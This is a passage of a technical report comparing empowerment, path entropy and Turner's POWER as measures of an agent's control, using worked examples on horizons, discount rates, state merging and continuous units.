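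Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) show how much this can matter in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*. In the "Windy Bridge" test, an agent on a grid can cross a three-step bridge over water to reach a larger open area, but wind sometimes blows it to a random neighbouring cell. If it falls into the water, it has no influence and scores zero. Open-loop empowerment falls towards the middle of the bridge because an agent following a fixed script often ends up in the water. An agent that moves towards higher open-loop scores therefore stays on the near side. With feedback, the scores rise steadily across the bridge. The two scores are equal without wind, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani designed the test to expose this difference, so it doesn't show how often open-loop scores are misleading in general.

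Their process empowerment is the largest mutual information between the final state and the agent's earlier actions and observed states, over all policies that respond to what the agent sees. This correctly gives the coin 1 bit. But the score also includes noise in the observed states, as they acknowledge. If the agent sees the coin and can do nothing about it, the face it saw still determines the final face, so process empowerment is again 1 bit. If the roulette wheel stops one step before the end, process empowerment is 4 bits just because the agent watched it (both values computed here).

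Tiomkin, Salge and Polani mention a purer version, in which the agent still responds to what it sees but only its actions count as the source of information. They leave it for later because it lacks an equally convenient algorithm. Its flaw is that actions that correct for noise have to vary with the noise, so they look random on their own. For example, an agent that always ends on heads turns the coin over half the time, so its actions alone give no information about the result. No policy can score above about 0.12 bits (computed here), although the agent controls the coin completely.

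Directed information avoids both errors. It is a quantity from information theory for systems with feedback, and it adds up what the actions contribute at each step beyond what earlier observations already predicted:

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₀, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ₊₁ | S₁, …, Sₜ),

where the sum runs over steps t and the bar means that the earlier states are known. For the coin, the toss contributes 0 bits, because no action affects it. The final face then contributes up to 1 bit, because once the agent has seen the coin, its action determines the result. If the agent can only watch, the final face contributes nothing, since the earlier observation already predicted it. Taking the largest value over all feedback policies gives another closed-loop capacity.

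The table compares these scores for three versions of the coin and for the reliable two-way switch (computed here). In the hidden version, the agent chooses without seeing the coin, and the POWER column gives the best average reward it can expect without that information.

| Situation | Open-loop empowerment | Process empowerment | Directed information | Choice of policy | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
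| Coin shown, agent may turn it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ⅔ |
| Coin shown, agent can only watch | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Coin hidden, agent may turn it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Reliable two-way switch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ⅔ |

Directed information and the choice of policy match POWER in all four rows on which situations give the agent control. The two measures differ from each other over longer horizons. Suppose the lamps of the two-way switch reset, and the agent presses a button at each of ten steps. Each press adds 1 bit of directed information, for a total of 10 bits. The choice of policy can still determine only which lamp is lit at the end, so its capacity stays at 1 bit (computed here).

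## How far ahead to look, and whether the route counts

A measure has to specify how many steps ahead it looks and whether it scores the whole route or only the final state. Over ten steps, the two-way switch whose lamps reset gives the agent 10 bits if every press counts, but only 1 bit if just the last one does. This difference is not caused by noise. Path entropy scores the whole route, while empowerment, as usually calculated, scores only the final state. POWER adds up the rewards at every step, giving later rewards less weight.

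### An open grid and a branching tree

Two worlds without randomness show how much the second choice matters (all figures were computed for this report). On an endless square grid, the agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells at each step and can always go back. In an endless tree, it takes one of two branches at each step and can never go back.

The grid offers 4ⁿ routes of n steps and the tree offers 2ⁿ, so an agent that moves at random has a path entropy of 2n bits on the grid and n bits in the tree. Each route through the tree ends in a different place, so the agent can end up in 2ⁿ places, but many routes on the grid end in the same cell, so there it can end up in only (n + 1)² cells. This is fewer than in Klyubin and colleagues' grid because the agent here cannot stand still. If the grid were coloured like a chessboard, the agent would change colour at every step, so after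 n steps it could only be on squares of one colour.

| Steps | Path entropy, grid | Path entropy, tree | Empowerment, grid | Empowerment, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3.17 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5.17 | 5 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 5.61 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 6.92 | 10 |

Path entropy is higher on the grid than in the tree at every horizon. Endpoint empowerment is 2 log₂(n + 1) bits on the grid and n bits in the tree, so the grid is ahead up to five steps and the tree from six onwards. The two measures disagree only because path entropy scores the whole route and endpoint empowerment scores only where it ends. Neither world has any noise, so the capacity from the agent's actions to its whole route equals the path entropy, 2n bits on the grid and n in the tree. If one scores the entropy of the endpoint alone for an agent that moves at random, the tree again overtakes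 the grid, this time at five steps (5 bits against 4.40).

After six steps, the 4,096 routes on the grid end in 49 cells, because a step east cancels a step west. Nothing cancels an irreversible choice, so each one adds a full bit to the endpoint score. With a long horizon, endpoint empowerment therefore ranks a world full of one-way doors above one where the agent can change its mind. This ranking is partly reasonable, since an agent in front of the doors does have more places to go. But most people who keep their options open also want to be able to back out, and that ability doesn't add to the number of endpoints.

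Empowerment can also stay the same when the agent goes through a door and loses options. In the endless tree, the first choice cuts the agent off from half of the places it could have reached, yet its empowerment is n bits both before and after, because new places have come within the horizon. If the tree stops after D forks, the score after d choices is n or D − d, whichever is smaller. Choices lower the score, by one bit each, only after the horizon reaches the end of the tree.

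*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks high empowerment goes to the top, where it can still choose any way down. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that optimal policies for a robot in a room with a vase tend not to break the vase straight away, since breaking it can only reduce the available options.

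To calculate POWER for the grid and the tree, we have to make them finite, so suppose the agent must stay where it is forever after six steps. As γ approaches 1, only the final place matters, and POWER approaches 49/50 = 0.980 on the grid and 64/65 ≈ 0.985 in the tree. As γ approaches 0, only the first step matters, and POWER approaches 4/5 on the grid and 2/3 in the tree. POWER is continuous in γ, so their order changes at some discount rate in between. These and all later POWER figures are for independent uniform rewards.

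### A choice that wears off

Suppose the agent sets a switch to "up" or "down" once and then leaves it alone. At every step, including the first, the switch flips by itself with probability 0.1. After n steps it is in the position the agent chose with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2. The table gives three scores in bits, computed for this report.

| Steps | Chance that the switch is as set | Empowerment over the final position | Path entropy | Capacity from the setting to the whole path |
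|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 2.88 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.008 | 5.22 | 0.53 |

Path entropy assumes that the agent picks the setting at random. The first position then contributes 1 bit, and each later step adds the entropy of one possible flip, 0.47 bits. After ten steps, the total is 5.22 bits, of which 0.53 are control and 4.69 are noise. A reliable switch scores 1 bit at every horizon, so the failing switch scores higher at any horizon longer than one step. Its lead grows with the horizon, while the agent's influence disappears.

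The last column is constant because the setting affects later positions only through the first one. Once the first position is known, the rest add no information about what the agent chose. Scoring the whole path therefore counts a brief influence in full, while scoring the end counts only the influence that remains. POWER depends on how much the agent cares about the early steps. It equals ½ + (2/15)(1 − γ)/(1 − 0.8γ), which is 0.63 for γ close to 0 and 0.55 at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, it approaches ½, the score of an agent with no influence.

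The fading happens because the agent acts only once. If it could set the switch again at every step, only the last setting would matter, and its endpoint empowerment would be 0.53 bits at every horizon.

### Picking the number of steps

A short horizon misses most of the surroundings. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent shut in a room with walls one step away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. From the middle of a room of 3 × 3 cells, an agent that can also stand still reaches five cells in one step, the same number as in an open field. With two steps it reaches 9 cells in the room and 13 in the field, and with 100 steps it still reaches 9 in the room but 20,201 in the field (computed here).

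A horizon can also be too long. In the 10 × 10 maze, Salge and colleagues suppose that 100 steps are enough to get from any cell to any other. Every cell then has the same empowerment, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, so the agent can no longer use it to choose where to go. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who knew and could do everything and had to take on limited forms to interact meaningfully with the world.

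Likewise, as γ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell in that maze approaches 100/101, because the agent has time to walk to the best cell and stay there (computed here). Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in this limit, POWER depends only on the long-run patterns of visits the agent can settle into, such as staying in one state or going round a cycle, and not on the route it takes to reach them. Two states that can reach each other with certainty therefore have equal POWER in the limit. So at very long horizons both measures ignore everything except irreversible differences, which a short horizon is most likely to miss.

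There is no rule for finding a horizon between these extremes. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) reports that the researchers informally worked out the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each experiment. It adds that the horizon, the length of a simulation step and the amount of noise depend on each other, so researchers have to choose them together for each new domain. Wissner-Gross and Freer's simulations also needed a horizon matched to each system. This weakens the claim that such scores specify no goal, because a researcher who lengthens the horizon until a wanted behaviour appears has used that behaviour to choose the score.

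Computation also limits the choice of horizon, because each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences. With simulation steps of 0.01, looking ahead one unit of time takes 100 actions. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut by Anthony and co-workers called impoverished empowerment. The method evaluates all short sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and extends only those. A little noise helps, because it favours sequences whose endpoints lie far apart and so overlap less. The result approximates empowerment over a longer horizon, but someone still has to choose that horizon.

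### Three outcomes now or five later

Suppose an agent is at one of two forks. At the first, it chooses immediately among three permanent outcomes. At the second, it takes one forced step and then chooses among five permanent outcomes. The calculations in this example were done for this report.

With a horizon of one step, path entropy and empowerment are both log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at the immediate fork and 0 at the delayed one. With a horizon of two steps, the delayed fork scores log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits and comes out ahead. POWER at the immediate fork is ¾, the average of the highest of three uniform rewards, whatever the discount rate. At the delayed fork, the forced step has an average reward of ½ and a weight of 1 − γ, and the best of the five outcomes averages 5/6 and has a weight of γ:

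POWER = ½(1 − γ) + (5/6)γ = ½ + γ/3.

The two forks have equal POWER at γ = 0.75. The delayed fork has more POWER than the immediate fork when the agent is more patient (higher γ), and less when the agent is less patient.

A fixed horizon does not account for how much the agent gains by waiting. Suppose an agent can choose among three outcomes now, or take a forced step first and then choose among more. A one-step horizon ignores the outcomes after the forced step, even if there are a thousand of them. A two-step horizon ranks four outcomes after the forced step above three now, because it does not penalize the delay. Using a discount rate instead balances the size of the gain against the delay.

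Ji and colleagues define a version of empowerment in which the discount rate γ sets the timescale, instead of a fixed horizon of n steps. They read the state at a random time, which is t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. They also replace fixed action sequences with "skills", policies that respond to what the agent observes. Empowerment is then the largest mutual information between the choice of skill and the state at the random time. At the immediate fork, the state they read is one of the three outcomes with probability γ and otherwise the starting state, which reveals nothing about the skill, so the score is γ log₂ 3. At the delayed fork, the score is γ² log₂ 5. The two are equal at γ = log₂ 3/log₂ 5 ≈ 0.68.

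The table shows where the order changes for several delayed forks, always against three outcomes now.

| What the agent must wait for | Fixed-horizon empowerment | Empowerment at a random time | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 outcomes after 1 forced step | horizon 2 | γ = 0.79 | γ = 0.83 |
| 5 outcomes after 1 forced step | horizon 2 | γ = 0.68 | γ = 0.75 |
| 1,000 outcomes after 1 forced step | horizon 2 | γ = 0.16 | γ = 0.50 |
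| 5 outcomes after 10 forced steps | horizon 11 | γ = 0.963 | γ = 0.972 |

The third row shows a difference that remains after discounting. Bits keep growing with the number of outcomes, so enough outcomes make up for almost any delay. But POWER can't exceed the highest possible reward, so an agent that already has three good outcomes gains at most ¼ from having a thousand. It will not wait for that gain unless it gives the later steps at least half the weight.

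Turner and colleagues complain that empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon and ignores the agent's discount rate. This is a fair complaint if the agent has a discount rate and the observer knows it. But an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals may not know its discount rate either, and then can't rank the immediate fork against the delayed one. Turner and colleagues' theorem about most reward functions holds for every discount rate, but it doesn't settle this comparison because no relabelling of outcomes turns an immediate fork into a delayed one. Their results favour the delayed fork for most reward functions only in the limit of γ = 1, where the forced step stops mattering.

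In one case in Turner's dissertation, the discount rate follows from the situation. An AI system does not yet know its objective, and at each step there is a probability p that a person tells it. Until then, the system does best by acting as though the reward in each state were (1 − p) times the state's average reward over the plausible objectives, plus p times the average optimal value from there, with a discount rate of (1 − p)γ. If p is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the rate while waiting is 0.891. The discount weights then add up to about 9 instead of 100, so the system looks roughly nine steps ahead while it waits, and much further once it has its objective (computed here).

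POWER assumes that the agent knows its goal from the start. The comparison of the forks also changes if the agent instead learns its goal one step from now. At the immediate fork it has to choose blindly and can expect only ½. At the delayed fork it knows its goal by the time it chooses and can expect ½ + γ/3, which is better at any discount rate. Even a delayed fork with two outcomes would be better than an immediate fork with three, since ½ + γ/6 is also above ½. The delay is an advantage here, although it lowers every score in the table.

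### Turner and colleagues' two counterexamples

Turner and colleagues argue more specifically against empowerment in an appendix to their paper. Their first counterexample is a state whose n-step empowerment alternates depending on whether n is even or odd. It therefore approaches no limit as the horizon grows, and long-run empowerment is undefined there.

Empowerment can keep oscillating as the horizon grows. In a made-up example, a harbour has four ferries to four islands, and every island sends its visitors back on the next boat. A traveller who starts at the harbour is on an island of their choice after any odd number of steps and back at the harbour after any even number. The harbour's empowerment is therefore 2 bits at every odd horizon and 0 at every even one. Its POWER is (0.8 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ), which approaches 0.65 as the discount rate γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues prove that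 POWER is continuous in the discount rate all the way to 1, so it always has such a limit.

One can defend the alternating score as correct, since after an even number of steps the traveller has no influence over where they are. It misleads only when someone uses a single horizon to summarise the harbour. The problem doesn't appear in Klyubin and colleagues' grids because their agents can also stand still. If travellers could stay on the islands, the harbour's empowerment would be 2 bits after one step and would not fall afterwards.

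The second counterexample is harder to answer, because changing the horizon doesn't help. Turner and colleagues compare two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over the route. In a small version, with numbers worked out here, the agent first goes to one of two black states and then to one of two red states, where it stays. In the linked world, each black state leads only to its own red state. In the free world, the agent can go from either black state to either red one. In both worlds, it can reach two black states at a horizon of one step and two red states at any longer horizon, so its empowerment is always 1 bit.

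Turner and colleagues suppose that the leftmost black state and the rightmost red state each have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0. The agent can collect both rewards in the free world but only one in the linked world. The free world has a POWER of ⅔ at every discount rate, because the agent gets the better black state and the better red state. The linked world offers only the better of two fixed pairs, which averages 37/60 ≈ 0.62 at γ = ½. The gap closes as γ approaches 0 or 1, because then only one of the two steps matters. Turner and colleagues prove that the freer state has strictly more POWER at any discount rate in between, whenever the rewards of different states are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

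They suggest fixing this by using the channel capacity between the agent's actions and the whole trajectory of states that follows, for agents with stationary policies, which always take the same action in the same state. But they do not work this out, and they conclude that POWER suits Markov decision processes better because it is defined in terms of optimal value. Turner's dissertation repeats the objection and the suggestion almost word for word.

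### Does scoring the trajectory answer the objection?

The repair works on both counterexamples. At the harbour, a traveller with a stationary policy always takes the same ferry, so the traveller has four possible trajectories and the score is 2 bits at every horizon. From the second step onwards, the linked world has two trajectories and scores 1 bit, while the free world has four and scores 2 bits.

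The repaired score also approaches a limit in every finite world as the horizon grows (argued here). The score never falls, because a longer record of states can't carry less information about the policy than a shorter one. It also can't exceed the logarithm of the number of policies, which is m log₂ k bits for m states with k actions each, so it must converge. This depends on the restriction to stationary policies without randomness. If the traveller may choose a new ferry on every visit to the harbour, the score rises by 2 bits every two steps without limit.

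The table compares the possible repairs (computed here).

| Score | Harbour | Linked world and free world |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment after exactly n steps | 2 bits if n is odd, 0 if n is even | 1 and 1 |
| Empowerment at a random time | approaches 1 bit as γ approaches 1 | γ and γ |
| Capacity to the whole trajectory, stationary policies | 2 bits | 1 and 2 |
| Path entropy, random choices | grows by 2 bits every two steps | 1 and 2 |
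| POWER | approaches 0.65 as γ approaches 1 | 0.62 and 0.67 at γ = ½ |

Ji and colleagues read the state at a random time, which removes the alternation by averaging over odd and even steps. Their score still can't distinguish the linked world from the free one, because it uses only one state. At any reading time, the agent has chosen between two states, and the score is the same whether or not its two choices were independent. Detecting the difference requires a record of the state at more than one time.

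Salge and colleagues had already mentioned such records as "interleaved" empowerment, in which some sensor readings come before some of the actions. They say it is subtle to interpret, because the score then partly reflects how rich the agent's own action history is. Tiomkin and colleagues' generalised empowerment also covers several later states, but its record starts only after the last action. With two actions, it would leave out the black state and so would not distinguish the two worlds.

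Action histories are a serious worry because they can give every state the same value, whatever the horizon. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that can sense every action it has taken. Every sequence of actions then produces a different reading, so the empowerment of every state is the logarithm of the number of sequences. Using the complete trajectory has the same effect when it reveals each move and every state allows the same number of moves, as with the jolts in Wissner-Gross and Freer's model.

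Scoring trajectories also brings back the preference for the open grid over the tree. The restriction to stationary policies weakens this preference slightly, because an agent that returns to a cell must leave it the same way each time. On the grid, this restriction allows 52 of the 64 three-step routes. But the n-step routes that go only north or east already number 2ⁿ, as many as in the tree, so the grid scores higher than the tree at every horizon (computed here).

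The most important difference from POWER is which routes should count. The traveller with a reliable ferry can wait, cross once or cross at every step, so the repaired empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits (computed here). POWER gives no credit for crossing at every step, because that policy is dominated. Turner and colleagues can argue that an option nobody would ever need should not count, but a count of trajectories cannot exclude it.

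Their argument depends on attaching rewards to states. If the only states are "on the mainland" and "on the island", no reward function can express the goal of a traveller who loves being at sea. With a third state, "on board", crossing at every step becomes the best policy for that traveller, so crossing then adds to POWER. Whether the route counts under POWER therefore depends partly on how finely one describes the states along it.

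## How finely to describe states, actions and time

All three measures start from lists of states, actions or time steps, so someone has to decide which outcomes, actions and moments to tell apart. For example, crossing the water at every step adds to a traveller's POWER only if "on board" is listed as a state. Treating several outcomes, actions or moments as one is called coarse-graining, or merging. Merging can change all three scores by different amounts, even though the world stays the same.

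### Merging outcomes

If the agent in the roulette room records only that the wheel has stopped, not which pocket the ball landed in, the 16 outcomes become one and path entropy falls from 4 bits to 0. Empowerment stays at 0.

A standard result, the data-processing inequality, explains why empowerment can never rise when outcomes merge (derived here). Let A be the action, Y the detailed outcome and Z the merged one, so that Y determines Z. One can count the information that A shares with Y and Z together in two ways, starting from either outcome:

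I(A;Y) + I(A;Z|Y) = I(A;Z) + I(A;Y|Z).

The second term is zero because Y determines Z, so I(A;Y) = I(A;Z) + I(A;Y|Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(A;Z) ≤ I(A;Y). This inequality holds for every probability distribution over actions, so it also holds for the maximum, the capacity. It holds even if Z is a noisy reading of Y, as long as the action affects the reading only through Y.

Entropy obeys a similar rule, H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y|Z). Path entropy therefore loses all the detail that merging removes, while the information shared with the action loses only the part that depended on the action. The rule for entropy requires Y to determine Z. For example, a lamp that is certainly red has zero entropy, but the readings of a sensor that reports red or green with equal probability have one bit.

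The table shows several mergings, computed here for random pressing and an independent uniform reward for each outcome on the list.

| Room | Outcomes told apart | Path entropy | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette room | 16 pockets | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Roulette room | Odd, even | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Roulette room | "The wheel has stopped" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reliable four-way switchboard | 4 lamps | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
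| Reliable four-way switchboard | Red or green, blue or white | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | 4 lamps | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | Red or green, blue or white | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Faulty four-way switchboard | Red or blue, green or white | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last two rows describe the same board with two outcomes each. Button 1 lights red or green and button 3 lights blue or white, so under the first merging, choosing between these buttons reliably determines the outcome. Every button lights red or blue half the time, so under the second merging, the outcome is a coin toss whichever button is pressed. Path entropy is 1 bit in both cases.

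The same inequality means that a finer description can reveal control that a coarser one leaves out. If the agent's sensor in the roulette room also detects which button is still warm from its finger, the room's empowerment rises from 0 to 2 bits, the same as that of the reliable four-way switchboard (computed here). The agent that can sense every action it has taken is a larger version of this case.

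No such inequality holds for POWER. Suppose a room has two buttons, and each spins its own wheel of 16 pockets. If all 32 pockets have independent rewards, POWER is about 0.54, because each wheel's average reward is usually close to ½. If the outcomes are described only as "left wheel" and "right wheel", POWER rises to ⅔ (computed here). Empowerment is 1 bit under both descriptions.

### An irrelevant coin

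Now suppose a fair coin is tossed each time the agent presses a button on the reliable four-way switchboard, and no button affects how it lands. The four outcomes become eight: red with heads, red with tails and so on. Path entropy rises from 2 to 3 bits. Empowerment stays at 2 bits, because the coin gives no information about which button the agent pressed.

POWER falls if each of the eight outcomes has its own independent uniform reward. The agent can choose the lamp but not the coin, so each button is worth the average of two draws. That average is below x with probability 2x² for x up to ½, and with probability 1 − 2(1 − x)² for larger x. The best of four such averages has an expected value of about 0.71, instead of 0.8. Adding more coins lowers POWER further. All figures were computed for this report.

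| Irrelevant coins | Path entropy | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 0.51 |

With ten coins, each lamp comes in 1,024 versions, and the average reward of every lamp is close to ½. The agent still fully controls the lamps, but its POWER is almost as low as in the roulette room.

POWER changes because the rewards are assigned to the eight outcomes rather than the four lamps. Independent draws for the outcomes make "red, heads" and "red, tails" as different in value as red and blue. Nearly every goal drawn this way depends partly on the coin, so the agent can satisfy it only partly. If the rewards are drawn for the lamps instead, and both versions of a lamp share its reward, POWER stays at 0.8 however many coins are tossed. Turner and colleagues' definition allows either distribution, but "independent and uniform"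 describes a different set of goals each time the list of states changes.

In Thorstad's Dreamland, the effect has the opposite sign. The agent there can choose among the added states, so giving them independent rewards raises POWER. In both cases, whether the change is correct depends on whether an agent might care about the added detail. The drop from 0.8 to 0.71 is correct for an agent that might have bet on the coin, but for one that wants only a coloured light it is an artefact of how the states were listed.

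### Who decides what to merge

Wissner-Gross and Freer measure path diversity over all of a system's degrees of freedom. Taken literally, this includes every coin in the room, but in practice the modeler decides what the system contains.

For empowerment, the agent's sensors determine how finely to describe states. Salge and colleagues show that if a programmer chooses the level of detail instead, it can create false differences in empowerment. In their example, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and a program rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0 it can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1. From 1.5 it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2. The agent therefore appears to have 1 bit of empowerment at 1.5 and none at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere. If the agent's own sensor rounded positions this way, the difference would be real.

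A designer can also choose the agent's sensors. Salge and colleagues suggest using a sensor that detects only location to make an agent concentrate on changing its location. This is useful in robotics, but it brings a purpose back into a score that is meant to need none, because the choice of sensor determines what the agent will try to influence.

Klyubin and colleagues tried using empowerment to choose an agent's sensors. The agent lived on an endless grid with a marker substance whose concentration fell with distance from a centre. A genetic algorithm varied the number of sensors and their positions relative to the agent, keeping the arrangements that gave the highest four-step empowerment. Near the centre, the sensors that evolved clustered around it. Far to one side, they stretched into a line that indicated roughly a heading. The researchers had to include a small penalty for each sensor.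 Some such penalty is unavoidable, because a sensor that distinguishes more states never gives lower empowerment, so empowerment alone provides no reason to merge states.

Salge and colleagues also describe a rule for merging starting situations. An agent that recognises only a rough context has an average empowerment between that of an agent with no information about the situation and that of one with complete information. The best context is the one with the least entropy that still gives as much empowerment as complete information. In an example computed here, a two-button room has one of two wirings and one of eight wall colours, with all combinations equally likely. A complete description takes 4 bits. A context that records only the wiring takes 1 bit and preserves the full 1 bit of empowerment, while one that records only the colour takes 3 bits and preserves none.

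A similar rule for outcomes might make path entropy measure control. The rule would merge any two outcomes whose relative odds are the same whichever button the agent presses, because telling them apart gives no information about the action. Merging them never lowers empowerment. In the roulette room, the rule merges all 16 pockets, so path entropy is 0. On the switchboard with the coin, it merges heads with tails, so path entropy is 2 bits. Both values equal the empowerment in those rooms (worked out here).

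The agreement breaks down in other cases. On the faulty switchboard, red and green are equally likely under button 1, but button 2 never lights red. No two lamps can be merged, so path entropy stays at 2 bits while empowerment is 1 bit. The rule removes noise that is separate from the agent's influence, like the coin, but not noise that is mixed in with it. On the panel with 99 red buttons and one blue button, there is nothing to merge, and pressing buttons at random still gives 0.08 bits instead of 1.

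In the last case, the agent sees how a coin lands and may then turn it over. Its actions don't affect the toss, so a description that keeps only what actions affect leaves out the result. POWER then falls from ⅔ to ½, as it does when the coin is hidden. An agent may need to know about events it can't control in order to control something else.

Even where the rule works, applying it requires the probability of every outcome after every action, which is the same information needed to compute empowerment directly.

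### Copies of a button

Lists of actions raise the same problem. If the reliable two-way switch gets six more buttons, all copies of the left one, then seven of its eight buttons light the left lamp. Under random pressing, the entropy of the outcome falls from 1 bit to ⅛ × 3 + ⅞ × 0.19 ≈ 0.54 bits. Empowerment and POWER are unchanged, because the agent can still light either lamp at will.

The maximum occupancy principle errs in the other direction. With β = 0, adding the six copies raises the value of one press from 1 bit to 3 bits (both results computed here).

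Mann and Garnett's default, which treats every path through future states as equally likely, avoids the problem with copies. The switch has two paths however many buttons it has, so its path entropy stays at 1 bit. But this default is sensitive to how finely states are described. Suppose an irrelevant coin is flipped only when the left lamp lights, and the state description includes the result. There are then three paths, two of them through the left lamp, so an agent following the default lights the left lamp two times in three instead of half the time (computed here).

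Merging duplicate actions doesn't change empowerment, so in a deterministic world impoverished empowerment keeps only one of the action sequences that lead to the same end state. Merging actions with different effects can lower both empowerment and POWER. Suppose the agent at the faulty switchboard wears thick gloves. It can aim at buttons 1 and 2 or at buttons 3 and 4, but chance decides which button of the pair it presses. Empowerment falls from 1 bit to ½ bit and POWER from 0.67 to 0.58, while path entropy under random pressing stays at 2 bits (computed here).

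### Units and time steps

Positions, speeds and pitches vary continuously, so they have no natural list of outcomes. The usual replacement for entropy is differential entropy, −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx, where p(x) is a probability density. Salge and colleagues warn that it cannot be interpreted like entropy, since it can be negative or infinite. Measured in metres, a position spread evenly over one metre has a differential entropy of 0 bits, and one spread over half a metre has −1 bit. Measured in centimetres, the same two spreads have 6.64 and 5.64 bits (computed here).

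Changing from metres to centimetres adds the same amount to every state's entropy, so comparisons between states stay the same. Other changes of scale can reverse them. Suppose one room produces a tone drawn uniformly from 100 to 200 hertz, and another produces one drawn uniformly from 1,000 to 1,200 hertz. Hertz and octaves are both valid scales for measuring the tones. In hertz, the entropies are 6.64 and 7.64 bits, so the second room has more variety. In octaves, they are −0.03 and −1.93 bits, so the first room has more (computed here).

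Mutual information is the same whether a frequency is measured in hertz or octaves, because the conversion loses nothing in either direction and the data-processing inequality therefore applies both ways. POWER is defined for a finite set of states, so one has to divide a continuous range into bins first. Suppose an agent can settle in any bin of a track. With ten bins per metre, its POWER is 0.909 on a one-metre track and 0.952 on a two-metre track. With a thousand bins per metre, the values are 0.9990 and 0.9995, which hardly differ. The longer track has 1 bit more empowerment at either resolution (computed here).

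Dividing time into steps causes a worse problem for path entropy. Kappen considers a system in which a step of length dt adds noise of variance ν dt. Each step contributes ½ log₂(2πe ν dt) bits, and shorter steps mean more steps over the same horizon. For ν = 1 and a horizon of one second, the path entropy is 2.0 bits with one step, 3.9 with ten, −127 with a hundred and −2,936 with a thousand (computed here). It falls without bound as dt shrinks to zero.

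Wissner-Gross and Freer avoid the divergence by letting their heat reservoir act at fixed intervals. The size of the path entropy then depends on the interval, and their derivation requires only that the interval be much shorter than the time over which the forces in the system change.

Kappen's remedy is to measure entropy relative to a reference process, a second system with the same noise but a different drift, meaning the direction in which the system tends to move when noise is left out. In one dimension, the relative entropy from a starting state x₀ is

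K(x₀) = ½ × the average of ∫ u²/ν dt,

where u is the difference between the two drifts along the path. The result is in natural units, and dividing by ln 2 gives bits. For u = 2, ν = 1 and one second, K is 2 natural units, or 2.9 bits, whatever the time step (computed here). The problem terms cancel because both systems have the same noise.

K can depend on the starting state, and Kappen concedes that its gradient may provide the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer report. But K depends just as much on the reference, which they do not specify. Suppose a particle has a drift of 2 on a slope and 0 on a plain. With free diffusion as the reference, K is 2 on the slope and 0 on the plain. With a reference that drifts at 2 everywhere, K is 0 on the slope and 2 on the plain (computed here). K measures how far the particle's dynamics depart from the reference, not how varied its paths are. Kappen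 interprets u as a control signal and K as the cost of applying it.

Entropy over a finite list also has a reference, the uniform distribution over that list. For N outcomes, H(Y) equals log₂ N minus the relative entropy between the actual probabilities and the uniform distribution, so merging or splitting outcomes changes the reference. Empowerment needs no outside reference, because it compares the outcome probabilities for each action with their average over all the agent's actions. The number d(a) in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the relative entropy between the probabilities for action a and that average (both identities worked out here).

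Shorter time steps do not cause the same problem for empowerment if the agent's total effort is limited. Tiomkin and colleagues computed the highest empowerment of a pendulum over half a second while repeatedly cutting the time step to a quarter, and the estimates converged. In a simple case where only the sum of the agent's pushes matters, dividing pushes of total variance P among n steps gives the same capacity for every n (worked out here). Without a limit on effort, each extra step would add new action sequences and could raise the score.

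For POWER, the discount rate γ has to change with the length of the time step. The delayed fork, with one forced step before five outcomes, has a POWER of ½ + γ/3. At γ = 0.8 this is 0.77, more than the 0.75 of an immediate choice among three. Describing the same wait as two half-steps while keeping γ at 0.8 changes the delayed fork's POWER to ½ + γ²/3 = 0.71, which is less than that of the immediate choice. Using √0.8 ≈ 0.89 for each half-step restores 0.77 (computed here).

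### Noise as resolution

Salge and colleagues conclude that empowerment is infinite when states and actions are continuous and there is no noise. An agent could then choose a position to unlimited precision and read it back exactly, and a real number can hold any amount of information. A computer simulation has finite precision, but empowerment can still reach the logarithm of the number of action sequences in every state, a result they call meaningless. Empowerment therefore needs an assumption about noise and a limit on the strength of actions, since an agent with unlimited strength could push hard enough to overcome any noise.

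Tiomkin and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the observation of the final state, which in effect sets how finely that state is observed. The table extends the one-dimensional example from the section on randomness, where the pushes have variance 3, to more sensors. As before, g is the amplification, N the variance of the jolts and M the variance of the sensor's error. All values are in bits and were computed for this report.

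| Sensor error M | N = 0, g = 1 | N = 0, g = 10 | N = 1, g = 1 | N = 1, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.12 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 4.12 | 7.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 1.00 | 1.00 |

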